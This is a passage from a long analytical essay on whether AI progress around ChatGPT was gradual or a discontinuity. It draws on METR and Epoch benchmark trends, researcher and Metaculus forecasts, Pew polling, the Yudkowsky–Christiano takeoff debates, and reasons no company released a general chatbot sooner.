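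The first of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, is also a test case for the discontinuity formula. It scored 136.6, 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 12 weeks earlier. At 6 points a year, that is 1.1 years of progress, so *D* is a little over ten months. But the record had risen by only 3 points a year between GPT-4's release and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and at that rate *D* is about two years. The margins of error on individual scores span several points, so neither figure is precise. Both are still well above the −8 months for GPT-3.5, although they come from a different measure.

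Epoch AI also analyzed the models together, without separating them by type, to find when the trend changed. It found that the rate of improvement rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out. It reports a similar acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. METR reports that in the latest version of those data, the horizon has doubled every 196 days over the full period, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

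Several things could make the acceleration look larger or more general than it is. Most of the tests that cover enough years are in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that tasks with answers that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The choice of tasks also matters. Changing to the new version of METR's task set was alone enough to shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. And in 2024 the leading models' time horizons were in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. However, Epoch's index also shows an acceleration, and it doesn't use human task times.

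The index can't test the launch of ChatGPT in the same way. Epoch AI has extended it back to December 2021 but urges caution about anything before 2023. It does include later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which belongs to the same series as the model behind the original ChatGPT. They score between 113 and 118, while the first GPT-4 scores 126. At the earlier pace of 8 points a year, that gap equals 12 to 20 months of progress. The Decoder calls GPT-4 an outlier at launch and notes that it led the index for about a year, whereas later models have typically led for seven weeks. If measured ability jumped in the period around ChatGPT, the jump more likely came with GPT-4 than with ChatGPT itself.

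Progress may have sped up again since. METR examined how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. It estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which makes the estimate difficult for outsiders to check.

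A sudden jump by the best models might now go unmeasured because the current tasks are too easy for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

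Progress can speed up without a jump. If the horizon doubles every three months instead of every six and a half, each model can still be only slightly better than the last. AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and accepts that progress has become faster only after two in a row. A gradualist can accept the acceleration after 2024, but that acceleration shows that a new way of training can change the pace across many tests at once.

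### Can someone always find a smooth measure afterwards?

Believers in a sudden takeoff can object that this proves very little, because technologies have many measurable properties and anyone who looks through enough of them afterwards will find one that rose smoothly. Such a measure can also miss jumps in particular skills. Arithmetic may well improve along a continuous S-shaped curve as models grow, but developers build models in only a few sizes, and the step up to GPT-3 took the skill from almost nothing to about halfway up the curve. A smooth chart of overall progress would have given little warning of that jump.

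The size of the jump depends heavily on whether progress is measured in doublings of the time horizon or in seconds gained. GPT-3 added seven seconds to GPT-2's horizon in 15 months. At that rate, GPT-3.5's extra 27 seconds equal 58 months of progress, which changes *D* from −8 months to three years. GPT-4's extra 174 seconds put it almost 15 years ahead of the previous linear trend, enough for AI Impacts to call the jump substantial. In March 2022, with only two earlier models to go on, nobody could have known from these data which scale was right.

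METR reports that an exponential curve fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. But that judgment was made afterwards, and two early points are too few to establish a trend, so a jump at GPT-3.5 could hardly have been called "robust" on either scale.

Someone who chooses a measure in hindsight can find a jump as easily as a smooth curve. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to a researcher's street, which jumped when the researcher's household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. The project's researchers excluded such measures because they reveal nothing about technology in general. Picking the one test on which GPT-3 leapt as evidence of sudden progress has the same problem as picking the one that rose evenly as evidence of gradual progress.

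The best reply is to fix a measure and test it on data that played no part in choosing it. Kwa and colleagues tried a version of this by leaving out the short tasks they had written for early models. The trend from 2023 to 2025, projected backwards, agreed with the one since 2019. They published their method in March 2025, and METR found that models released over the rest of that year continued the exponential growth. The part of the curve that includes ChatGPT is retrospective, but the results since publication could have contradicted the trend.

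The measure picked up the acceleration of 2024, which it would have hidden if it smoothed over every change. The method also has no obvious way of forcing the points into a line, because release dates play no part in estimating a model's horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and are used only to plot the results.

This answers the objection for measured ability, but Yudkowsky's version goes further. He doubts that a smooth curve will measure the things that matter to people, and a set of software tasks doesn't measure how useful a chatbot is to someone who has never written a prompt. Obsolete argues that GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and that training models to follow them crossed a threshold that made far more possible than a few extra points on a benchmark would have. If so, usable ability may have risen steeply while task length rose slowly, from nine seconds to 36. The same article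 dates the first model to cross that threshold, text-davinci-001, to 2021. A proper test would need records of what untrained people managed to do with each product between 2020 and 2023, and comparisons of which answers people prefer are a poor substitute.

### How much Google DeepMind relies on continuity

Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden affects which safety methods are worth pursuing for a developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach. One of its assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually.

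Shah and colleagues argue that if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, its developers would very likely fail to foresee some major problem. They judge that AI progress does not look this discontinuous, so developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. Developers can also plan for what might arise over the next several increases in scale and leave much more powerful systems for later.

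The assumption limits progress per unit of input, not per year. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate research and development, including research on AI, and set off a runaway feedback loop. If that loop produced ten years' worth of research in one year, ability could advance by ten years' worth in that year without violating their assumption. Under AI Impacts' formula, which uses calendar time, this would be a jump of nine years. The two definitions of continuity give the same result only while inputs keep growing at their usual pace, as they more or less did before ChatGPT.

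ChatGPT fits the assumption well if "capabilities" means measured ability, because instruction tuning took very little computation and changed test scores very little. Reasoning models fit less easily, because they brought a gain of perhaps one or two years of progress on Epoch's index. Laboratories were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning at the time, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that input grew gradually. But even a two-year gain is tiny compared with the leap from chatbots to an AI that makes all human work obsolete. The record is much stronger evidence against a jump of that size than against several smaller ones.

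A particular skill can also cross a threshold quickly even if general ability improves continuously. For misuse, Shah and colleagues test for such thresholds. Google DeepMind identifies the capability level at which someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and ties it to a test score. It can then forecast when models will reach that score and have safeguards ready in time.

This works only if the score rises visibly before the danger arrives, which depends on what the test measures. In the earlier example of a 50-step job, a developer who counted only finished jobs would see almost no progress until the error rate per step fell below 10%, and then a steep rise. A developer who counted errors at each step could track the improvement throughout and estimate when finished jobs would start to appear.

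## Who was surprised, and by how much

On the gradualist reading, AI test scores rose smoothly, and ChatGPT felt like a breakthrough because people's opinion of AI jumped when it was released. Several groups recorded what they expected beforehand or believed afterwards, so we can check when each changed its mind and what it had been wrong about.

### OpenAI's own staff

Before the launch, OpenAI employees guessed in an internal Slack poll how many users ChatGPT would get. Most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). When someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. The betting pool in the account that Willison (2023) quotes may have been the same contest or a separate one. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, ten times the pool's highest guess and 20 to 100 times the typical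 Slack guess.

These user numbers are less reliable than their fame suggests. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* traces the figure of one million users to a tweet by Altman, and the figure of 100 million within two months to estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic measurement company. The Verge gives "more than 30 million" for the same date. The mobile game Pokémon GO spread considerably faster than ChatGPT in 2016, though it had months of advance publicity, while AI Impacts found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch. Even so, the game's growth shows that millions of people can take up a product within weeks for reasons unrelated to a leap in AI.

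OpenAI's staff misjudged demand for ChatGPT, which they had tried and not thought much of. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman told *Forbes* (quoted in Willison 2025). About 50 friends and relatives had tested a prototype. Liam Fedus recalled that only about a tenth of them used it every day, although two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

### Machine-learning researchers

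AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and again in autumn 2023. The second survey had 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as the first and 15% of the people contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). All had recently published at one of six leading venues. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

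In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047. The forecast had shifted by 13 years in 14 months, after shifting by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The forecast for a similar question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation, moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 dates are about 70 years apart even though the two questions describe nearly the same event, so neither date deserves much trust. The shift toward earlier dates is more reliable because it appears in both forecasts.

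This change shouldn't be attributed entirely to ChatGPT, because GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's first Claude models and two prominent open letters about AI safety also came out between the surveys. The two surveys were also more than a year apart, so they can't show whether opinion shifted in one week or gradually over months.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and 11 of the tasks moved later. Most of the 32 were already expected within about a decade, which left less room for change. But if researchers had just discovered that existing models were far more capable than they had thought, they would presumably have expected many of these tasks much sooner. They seem instead to have revised their general sense of where the field was going. Essay writing, which caused much of the early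 excitement, had even arrived on time. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander marveled that a panel of 352 experts had predicted in 2016 that AI would be writing high-school history essays in about 2023.

Some of the revised forecasts were still far too cautious. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI settled one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations, within little more than three years.

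Researchers hardly changed their views on takeoff. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after reaching the level in the main question. The median chance of an explosion in technological progress within those two years stayed at 20%. Researchers treated whatever they learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as evidence about when advanced AI would arrive, not about how suddenly it would improve afterwards.

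### Forecasters and AI safety readers

Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of volunteer forecasters. In one of its questions, they predict when a single AI system will be able to do four tasks, including language tests and a video game. The question sets a fairly low bar for "general" AI, but forecasters have been answering it since well before ChatGPT.

| Date of the forecast | Year they expected |
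|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | as late as 2047 |
| 19 April 2022 | 2032 |
| 9 December 2022 | 2027 |
| March 2023 | 2025 |

The first two figures come from a comment on *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, a forum post from April 2022. The last comes from Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). Between October 2021 and the week after ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus forecast moved earlier by about 20 years, and 15 of those years came off by April 2022, before the launch. A blogger who looked at the forecast nine days after the launch thought ChatGPT had moved it little, if at all. Over the next few months, which included the release of GPT-4, it moved earlier by about two more years.

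Forecasts on a Metaculus question with more demanding tests shifted more, but a chart of that question in Chris_Leong's thread suggests that much of the change came before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported after GPT-4's release that the expected date had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. In the chart, Gwern saw the dates drift later throughout 2021 and then "drop over like a stone" from about December. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to date the turn so exactly, and described a steep fall in early 2022 followed by a near plateau.

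The most likely cause is a run of new models that spring, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system that could both handle language and play games. Gato did both, and the forecaster moved their date from 2034 to 2026. Some of the movement may also have come from new forecasters. About 60 joined the easier question within a few days that April, increasing the total by roughly a fifth.

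Forecasters did not update steadily as models improved. Their predicted date moved 15 years later during a period of progress, then moved back more quickly. One commenter wondered whether the long wait for GPT-4 had caused the first shift, which would mean forecasters were treating a gap between announcements as a gap in progress. Extrapolating the trend in their forecasts worked no better. Someone in Chris_Leong's thread fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that the predicted date would meet the current date in October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022 put that meeting point at October 31, 2023.

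In forum discussions, several people who followed AI safety said that ChatGPT had barely changed their expectations. One had already been convinced by GPT-3, which could learn new patterns from a few examples and write passable code. Another had used earlier language models and kept the same forecast, but said the launch made AGI arriving early feel more real. A third remembered dismissing ChatGPT as a refined InstructGPT with a web page, but admitted that they hadn't tried it at the time and later found it much more useful than GPT-3. One reader was less prepared for ChatGPT, having dismissed language models since GPT-2 and found InstructGPT not good enough to change that view.

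Commenters on such forums are self-selected, and people like to remember having seen something coming. The late converts also had a reasonable defense. An anonymous commenter in Chris_Leong's thread pointed out that news about AGI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams. Only by using the systems could an outsider tell that GPT-4 worked and that IBM's Watson, an earlier, heavily promoted AI system, did not. Anyone who relied on that test had only had the important evidence for a few months.

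### The public

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
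| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern had hardly changed by the second poll, which began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot already had more than a million users. Concern rose by 14 points over the next eight months and then stopped rising. Microsoft's trouble with Sydney, the launch of GPT-4 and the open letters also came during those months. If there was a public awakening, it happened in 2023 rather than in the week of ChatGPT's release.

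The question measures feelings, and people can become more worried about a technology without thinking it more capable. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern rose between 2021 and 2023 by 18 points among people aged 65 and over and by 11 points among adults under 30. Yet in Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 28% of adults 50 and older said they used ChatGPT, compared with 57% of those under 50. Only 18% of all adults had tried it in 2023, so much of the new concern probably came from what people heard about AI rather than from using it.

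That complicates the account of ChatGPT as a demonstration that let ordinary people see for themselves. The account fits adults under 30 better, because their concern has kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while their use of chatbots has become routine.

### Several jumps at different times

Forecasters made their largest revision in early 2022, OpenAI's staff discovered the demand for ChatGPT that December, and public concern rose during 2023. Researchers changed their minds after the forecasters, either before the public or at the same time. This sequence counts against the view that AI abilities jumped in November 2022, because the forecasters, who were watching most closely, had revised their forecasts months earlier and made no comparable revision when ChatGPT came out. It also supports Christiano's guess that GPT-4 would have closed the gap between public perception of AI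 and its actual ability if ChatGPT hadn't, since most Americans' feelings about AI had not changed before the months in which GPT-4 came out.

The forecasters may have been responding to a real burst of ability in early 2022, as a believer in sudden progress could argue. The new models of that spring were impressive, but GPT-3.5, which dates from the same months, was slightly below the earlier trend in the length of tasks it could complete.

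Specialists also noticed progress in bursts, which is a more serious difficulty for gradualists. Steady progress did not give experts as a group plenty of warning. The researchers' central forecast barely moved for six years, even though GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT appeared in that time. A government that asked the field for its opinion in the summer of 2022 would have heard roughly what it would have heard in 2016. People who studied test results had warning, but evidently not everyone who published machine learning papers studied them.

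### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI. His essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Nobody wants to look panicky, so people stay calm while they check how others are reacting, and they see the others staying calm for the same reason.

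Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. It helps mainly by letting people leave without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He did not expect any development in AI to do this for AGI. He thought people who waited until worrying was respectable would wait until it was too late, so they should decide now whether to act.

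Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts and lead author of the researcher surveys, disputed the comparison in an essay. Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes groups too slow, but doubts that alarms fix this, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while a real alarm rang. In another test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and many grew more and more nervous. She guesses that an alarm helps partly by giving cautious people something objective to point to, so that they don't have to defend their own judgment.

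The larger disagreement is about what happens without an alarm. Grace understands Yudkowsky to mean that people's professed uncertainty will stay much the same until AGI arrives. She expects concern to build through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few people who speak up early despite the embarrassment. This process may be too slow, but it doesn't need a single event to start it. She takes no position on whether such an event will happen.

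### Whether ChatGPT set one off

By 2023 some people thought there had been a fire alarm for AI. One forum commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had been wrong to say there wouldn't be one, since nobody in 2017 could have predicted how mainstream the subject would become. In Chris_Leong's thread, Ben Pace suggested that the collapse in the Metaculus forecasts might be the alarm, then withdrew the idea because most governments had never heard of Metaculus. Someone replied with a poll from that April in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

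The researcher surveys suggest that Yudkowsky was right about the silence beforehand. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the median respondent already put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Grace and colleagues got the same medians in 2023, and the share who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose only slightly, to 70%. Anonymous opinion about the danger had hardly changed, but in the meantime public letters about it had attracted many signatures, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union had begun to discuss regulation. This is consistent with embarrassment having kept privately worried people quiet until something reduced it, but that explanation is an inference, because the signatories and the survey respondents were different groups.

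Yudkowsky's prediction that nothing would reduce the stigma of worrying publicly about very powerful AI has done worse, since doing so no longer marks anyone as a crank. The commenter who declared him wrong also worried that the concern might last only a year, and that people would later dismiss AI risk as a stale problem from 2023, but the concern has lasted. About half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI in every Pew Research Center poll since then. In 2026 employees of leading AI companies and the heads of OpenAI publicly called for ways to control the pace of AI progress.

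In another exchange in Chris_Leong's thread, however, one person argued that an alarm is still an alarm if everyone in the room is deaf, and Pace replied that the whole point of the fire alarm analogy is the alarm's effect on behavior. By his standard, ChatGPT falls short. Pew Research Center found that in February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, while 67% had little or no confidence that their government could regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024. If the awakening of 2023 had produced the means to pace AI research, the employees would hardly have needed to make their appeal.

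This situation is more like Grace's picture, in which nervous people sit listening to the alarm and wait for instructions, than Yudkowsky's, in which people stay calm in the smoke. But she was only partly right to expect concern to build gradually, because among Americans over 30 it rose mainly in the first two years after 2021 and has been roughly level since. And once most people say openly that they are worried, embarrassment can't be the main reason so little has followed. Competition between companies and the lack of anyone with the authority to slow them all down are more plausible reasons.

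### The disappointment over GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, by contrast, many commentators took it as a sign that AI progress was stalling. People working on AI safety worried that the release had given officials such as David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, a false sense of security.

Some of the anger had little to do with progress. OpenAI had withdrawn its previous model, GPT-4o, and Heath reports in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that users missed talking to it so much that the company quickly brought it back. Nick Turley, who had led ChatGPT's development from the start, had not expected the backlash. OpenAI had again misjudged how the public would receive a model its staff knew well, even though the company had far more experience by then and 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

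GPT-5's programming scores showed that measured ability had not stalled. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predictions from a group in which half expected human-level AI by 2030. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right. AI improved about as fast in 2025 as this group had predicted, even though many people concluded that year that it was slowing down.

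Part of the explanation is what gradualists would expect. OpenAI had released several reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its customers had already seen much of the improvement. But steady growth and frequent releases explain only why people were unimpressed. To be disappointed, they must have expected more than they got, perhaps because they took the name to mean another step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. So the public can overestimate a model's ability as well as be slow to recognize it.

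How surprised people were also depended on the kind of improvement. Anyone could see the difference between ChatGPT and the chatbots they had tried before, but it takes some expertise to see that a model has become better at research mathematics or at repairing a large program. Someone who asks it to plan a holiday may notice only that its tone has changed. The public was astonished in 2022 by a model that was barely better than its predecessors on standard tests, and disappointed in 2025 by a much stronger one. Public reaction to a product is therefore poor evidence of whether AI ability has jumped or stopped improving.

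Most Americans don't seem to have been reassured. Two months before GPT-5 came out, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and ten months after, 52% were.

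## Why nobody had released such a product sooner

The gradualist view relies on the premise that competitors find cheap, valuable improvements early. If a cheap round of training could turn a language model into a product that a million people tried within five days, gradualists need to explain why no company had offered one earlier. OpenAI had published its training method in early 2022, and developers could pay to use closely related models for most of that year.

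### Christiano's premise and Yudkowsky's answer

In the 2021 debates, Christiano argued that small ideas that take little work should rarely have large effects, and that exceptions should be rarer the more people have searched a field. He reasoned that large improvements to a technology generally take a lot of work, which he considered a strong fact about technology, and that larger rewards generally attract more people, which he considered a slightly weaker fact about sociology.

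The premise supports much weaker conclusions in fields where few people are looking for improvements. Christiano used this to explain DeepMind's success at Go, since he thought hardly anyone had invested in improving Go programs. He estimated that these programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best one from 2012, or 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, he guessed that it was about ten years ahead of schedule, enough to meet AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

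Yudkowsky answered that even people with money at stake often miss the obvious. Shares were falling sharply at the time over troubles at Evergrande, a Chinese property company, that he had read about several weeks earlier. He thought investors had also been late to react to Covid and the mortgage crisis. Far more people can trade shares than can build AI, and he asked why wise investment should force AI's economic effects to arrive early and smoothly if even stock markets move suddenly. Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5% over a few days after drifting down 2.5% in the previous two weeks, and let readers draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky replied that 2% was close to noise and that he had meant the wider swings closer to Evergrande.

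Yudkowsky agreed that improvements often take a lot of work, but he thought Christiano's conclusion also required that a decisive advance cost something like $100 billion, and that several companies first spend $10 billion and get a lot for it. He thought that 20 or 200 people were sometimes enough. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that OpenAI had around 300 employees when it released ChatGPT, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But OpenAI had also projected spending more than $416 million on computing and data in 2022, which few small teams could afford.

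Rob Bensinger, another participant, added that even a perfectly efficient market can't anticipate facts that nobody has discovered. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's account of its safety approach, replied that if new discoveries very rarely have large immediate effects in other fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. ChatGPT doesn't settle that dispute, because OpenAI had already published the main method behind the product. A competitive industry should find it easier to use published knowledge than to discover something new, so failing to use it would count more heavily against the premise than failing to make a discovery.

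### Outside developers had little freedom to build it

In January 2023, Altman said he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot on OpenAI's model, which made outside developers sound slow. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said OpenAI had long believed that people would want to use language models through dialogue. "We kept trying to get people to build it," but "people wouldn't quite do it." OpenAI eventually built one itself, although he said "the pieces were there for a while".

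When OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for its API that November, tens of thousands of developers were already using it. But the company reviewed applications before they went live, and it was especially strict about chatbots. In a thread on its developer forum, *Safety guidance*, an OpenAI employee told someone building a general chatbot that "today open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case". According to documentation that developers quoted in the thread, OpenAI did occasionally approve social chatbots, but only if the developer could reliably confine them to a few topics. The thread probably dates from 2021, because it refers to the rules by a name that OpenAI dropped that November.

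Another forum answer, in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, gave the reasons for refusing open-ended chatbots: people might become attached to them, misuse them or ask them for medical or legal advice. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI had changed its rules halfway through a project and no longer allowed the application. These restrictions gave companies considering a general chatbot good reason to spend their money on something else.

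At least one person had built a similar product before ChatGPT. In 2020 the game designer Jason Rohrer used GPT-3 to create Project December, a website where anyone could talk to a chatbot or design their own. One man used it to make a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. NDTV reports that OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project or shut it down, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add it and lost his access to GPT-3. His chatbots ran on a much weaker model than ChatGPT, and the one imitating Shakespeare gave rambling answers, but he had evidently seen that people might want to talk to a language model.

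OpenAI relaxed its controls shortly before it launched ChatGPT. Developers needed approval to launch an application until 25 October 2022 and had to register their applications until 9 November, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so outsiders had 36 days to launch a product without waiting for permission. OpenAI may have begun to accept open-ended chatbots earlier, but the changelog doesn't give a date. Altman may also have been encouraging developers to build narrower products that used dialogue. Even so, his surprise that nobody had built a general chatbot is hard to reconcile with his company's rules.

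An outside company could also have sold a similar chatbot, but it would have struggled to give one away on ChatGPT's scale. Commenting on the Altman transcript, Christiano attributed much of the excitement to anyone being able to use the chatbot at OpenAI's expense. Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per conversation. At three cents per conversation, a million people having 20 conversations each a month would cost $600,000 a month. That would be a serious expense for a startup, which would also have had to pay any markup OpenAI charged.

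Once these obstacles were gone, companies moved quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reports that when OpenAI began selling access to ChatGPT's model in March 2023, Snap already had a chatbot that used it and the study service Quizlet had a virtual tutor. By then companies knew that the public liked talking to chatbots, so their speed doesn't show what they would have done a year earlier. But the premise is about rivals who are free to compete, and outside developers weren't free to do so for most of the period.

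### Laboratories with their own chatbots

Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had their own models and didn't need OpenAI's permission. Schulman told Patel that many people had been thinking about chat, and named two Google chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. Judging by the examples in Google's papers, he thought they were very good at conversation but suited mainly to fun uses, such as pretending to be a character. He didn't think they were "so functional" that they could help him reorganize his code. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback that could search the web for evidence, but DeepMind didn't release it to the public.

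Anthropic may have been closest to such a product. According to Christiano, it had trained an "extremely similar conversational agent" long before ChatGPT came out and used it for research, attracting almost no attention. He said this was deliberate, even though Anthropic believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. He approved of the restraint, but it fits poorly with his premise that companies take valuable opportunities when they see them.

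Google had more to lose from a bad answer. Christiano thought confident false statements were a major obstacle to Google deploying a language model in any form. Its search business, which people trust for facts, had brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, according to Kahn. Embarrassing answers were also easy to get from the models of the time. One developer on OpenAI's forum tried a general-knowledge chatbot built on GPT-3 without the company's content filters. It gave good travel advice, then repeatedly said that using racist words was not racist.

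OpenAI put considerable work into this problem. *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) describes the guidelines OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT's behavior, dated July 2022, over four months before the launch. The chatbot was supposed to refuse requests for pornography and, on subjects such as racism, to describe other people's views instead of judging groups as good or bad. A company with only a fluent chatbot would have needed to do similar work before risking its reputation by releasing it.

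These rival chatbots are also relevant to Habryka's complaint that colleagues had doubted RLHF's commercial value because so few companies were working on it. Christiano thought that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3, would have built "this or something else equally good" without the earlier safety work. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because he cared about safety too and might have avoided RLHF if convinced that it mainly helped sell products. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have avoided it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

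Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at organizations with no connection to Christiano. Sparrow only partly meets that standard. DeepMind was a separate and very capable laboratory that was using RLHF before ChatGPT came out, but Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had worked with Christiano at OpenAI. RLHF seems to have spread largely through people who already knew it, which is slower and more haphazard than a market in which every company searches independently. Still, DeepMind had a working example only months after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default.

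### OpenAI nearly left its own chatbot unused

OpenAI had a working chatbot and was willing to risk releasing it, but came close to passing it over. Brockman told Kahn that early testers hadn't taken to the chatbot because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right training data. It returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort, and Brockman remembered thinking, "I don't know if this is going to work."

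GPT-4 was another distraction. Schulman said that people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while" after they saw what the first instruction-tuned versions of GPT-4 could do. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman explained that whenever the company has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. He said his mistake was failing to predict that people would love GPT-3.5. OpenAI had to pay its approximately 200 testers to use the unreleased chatbot. Brockman saw the launch mainly as a way to get the company's servers and software ready for GPT-4, the model he expected to change the world.

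Small trials may be a poor way to detect this kind of demand. Only a handful of the friends and relatives who tried the prototype used it daily, which must have looked discouraging. But a product that a tenth of people use regularly is an enormous success if everyone can try it. In 2026 Brockman put ChatGPT's users at a billion, a little over a tenth of the world's population.

### Hard to build, risky to release or easy to overlook

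The difficulty of building a good chatbot explains some of the delay, especially for outsiders. They couldn't train a model like GPT-3.5, and Schulman thought that even if they had access to fine-tune it, getting close to ChatGPT would have been "non-trivial". Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the large laboratories. Microsoft launched its Sydney chatbot in February 2023, and Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude followed in March. The companies could not have done this within four months of ChatGPT's release unless they already had most of what they needed, although Sydney's behavior suggests that it was harder to make a chatbot dependable than impressive.

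Fear of embarrassment explains more of the laboratories' delay. But ChatGPT's release changed how much Google and Microsoft thought they could gain from a chatbot, or lose by not having one, without making their models any more truthful. Google reportedly declared a "code red", and both companies then accepted risks they had avoided a few months earlier. This suggests they had been cautious partly because they underestimated demand. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because OpenAI had also reduced the risk by going first. Another chatbot that made things up was less of a scandal after millions of people had seen ChatGPT do it.

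OpenAI is the clearest case of overlooked demand, since neither difficulty nor fear of embarrassment explains why it set aside a chatbot it already had and later expected so little from it. Yudkowsky's comparison with financial markets fits, because the people closest to the available evidence misread it even though it was worth billions of dollars. Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have understood at least some of the value of a public demonstration and chosen not to give one. Such restraint can delay a product only until a less cautious company releases one.

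### How much of the premise survives

The competition premise did not hold for products over a period of months. After InstructGPT became OpenAI's default, nobody released a comparable assistant to the general public for another ten months. Nothing in the market forced the timing. The date could easily have been different if Brockman's team had waited for GPT-4, or if OpenAI had let developers build open-ended chatbots in 2021.

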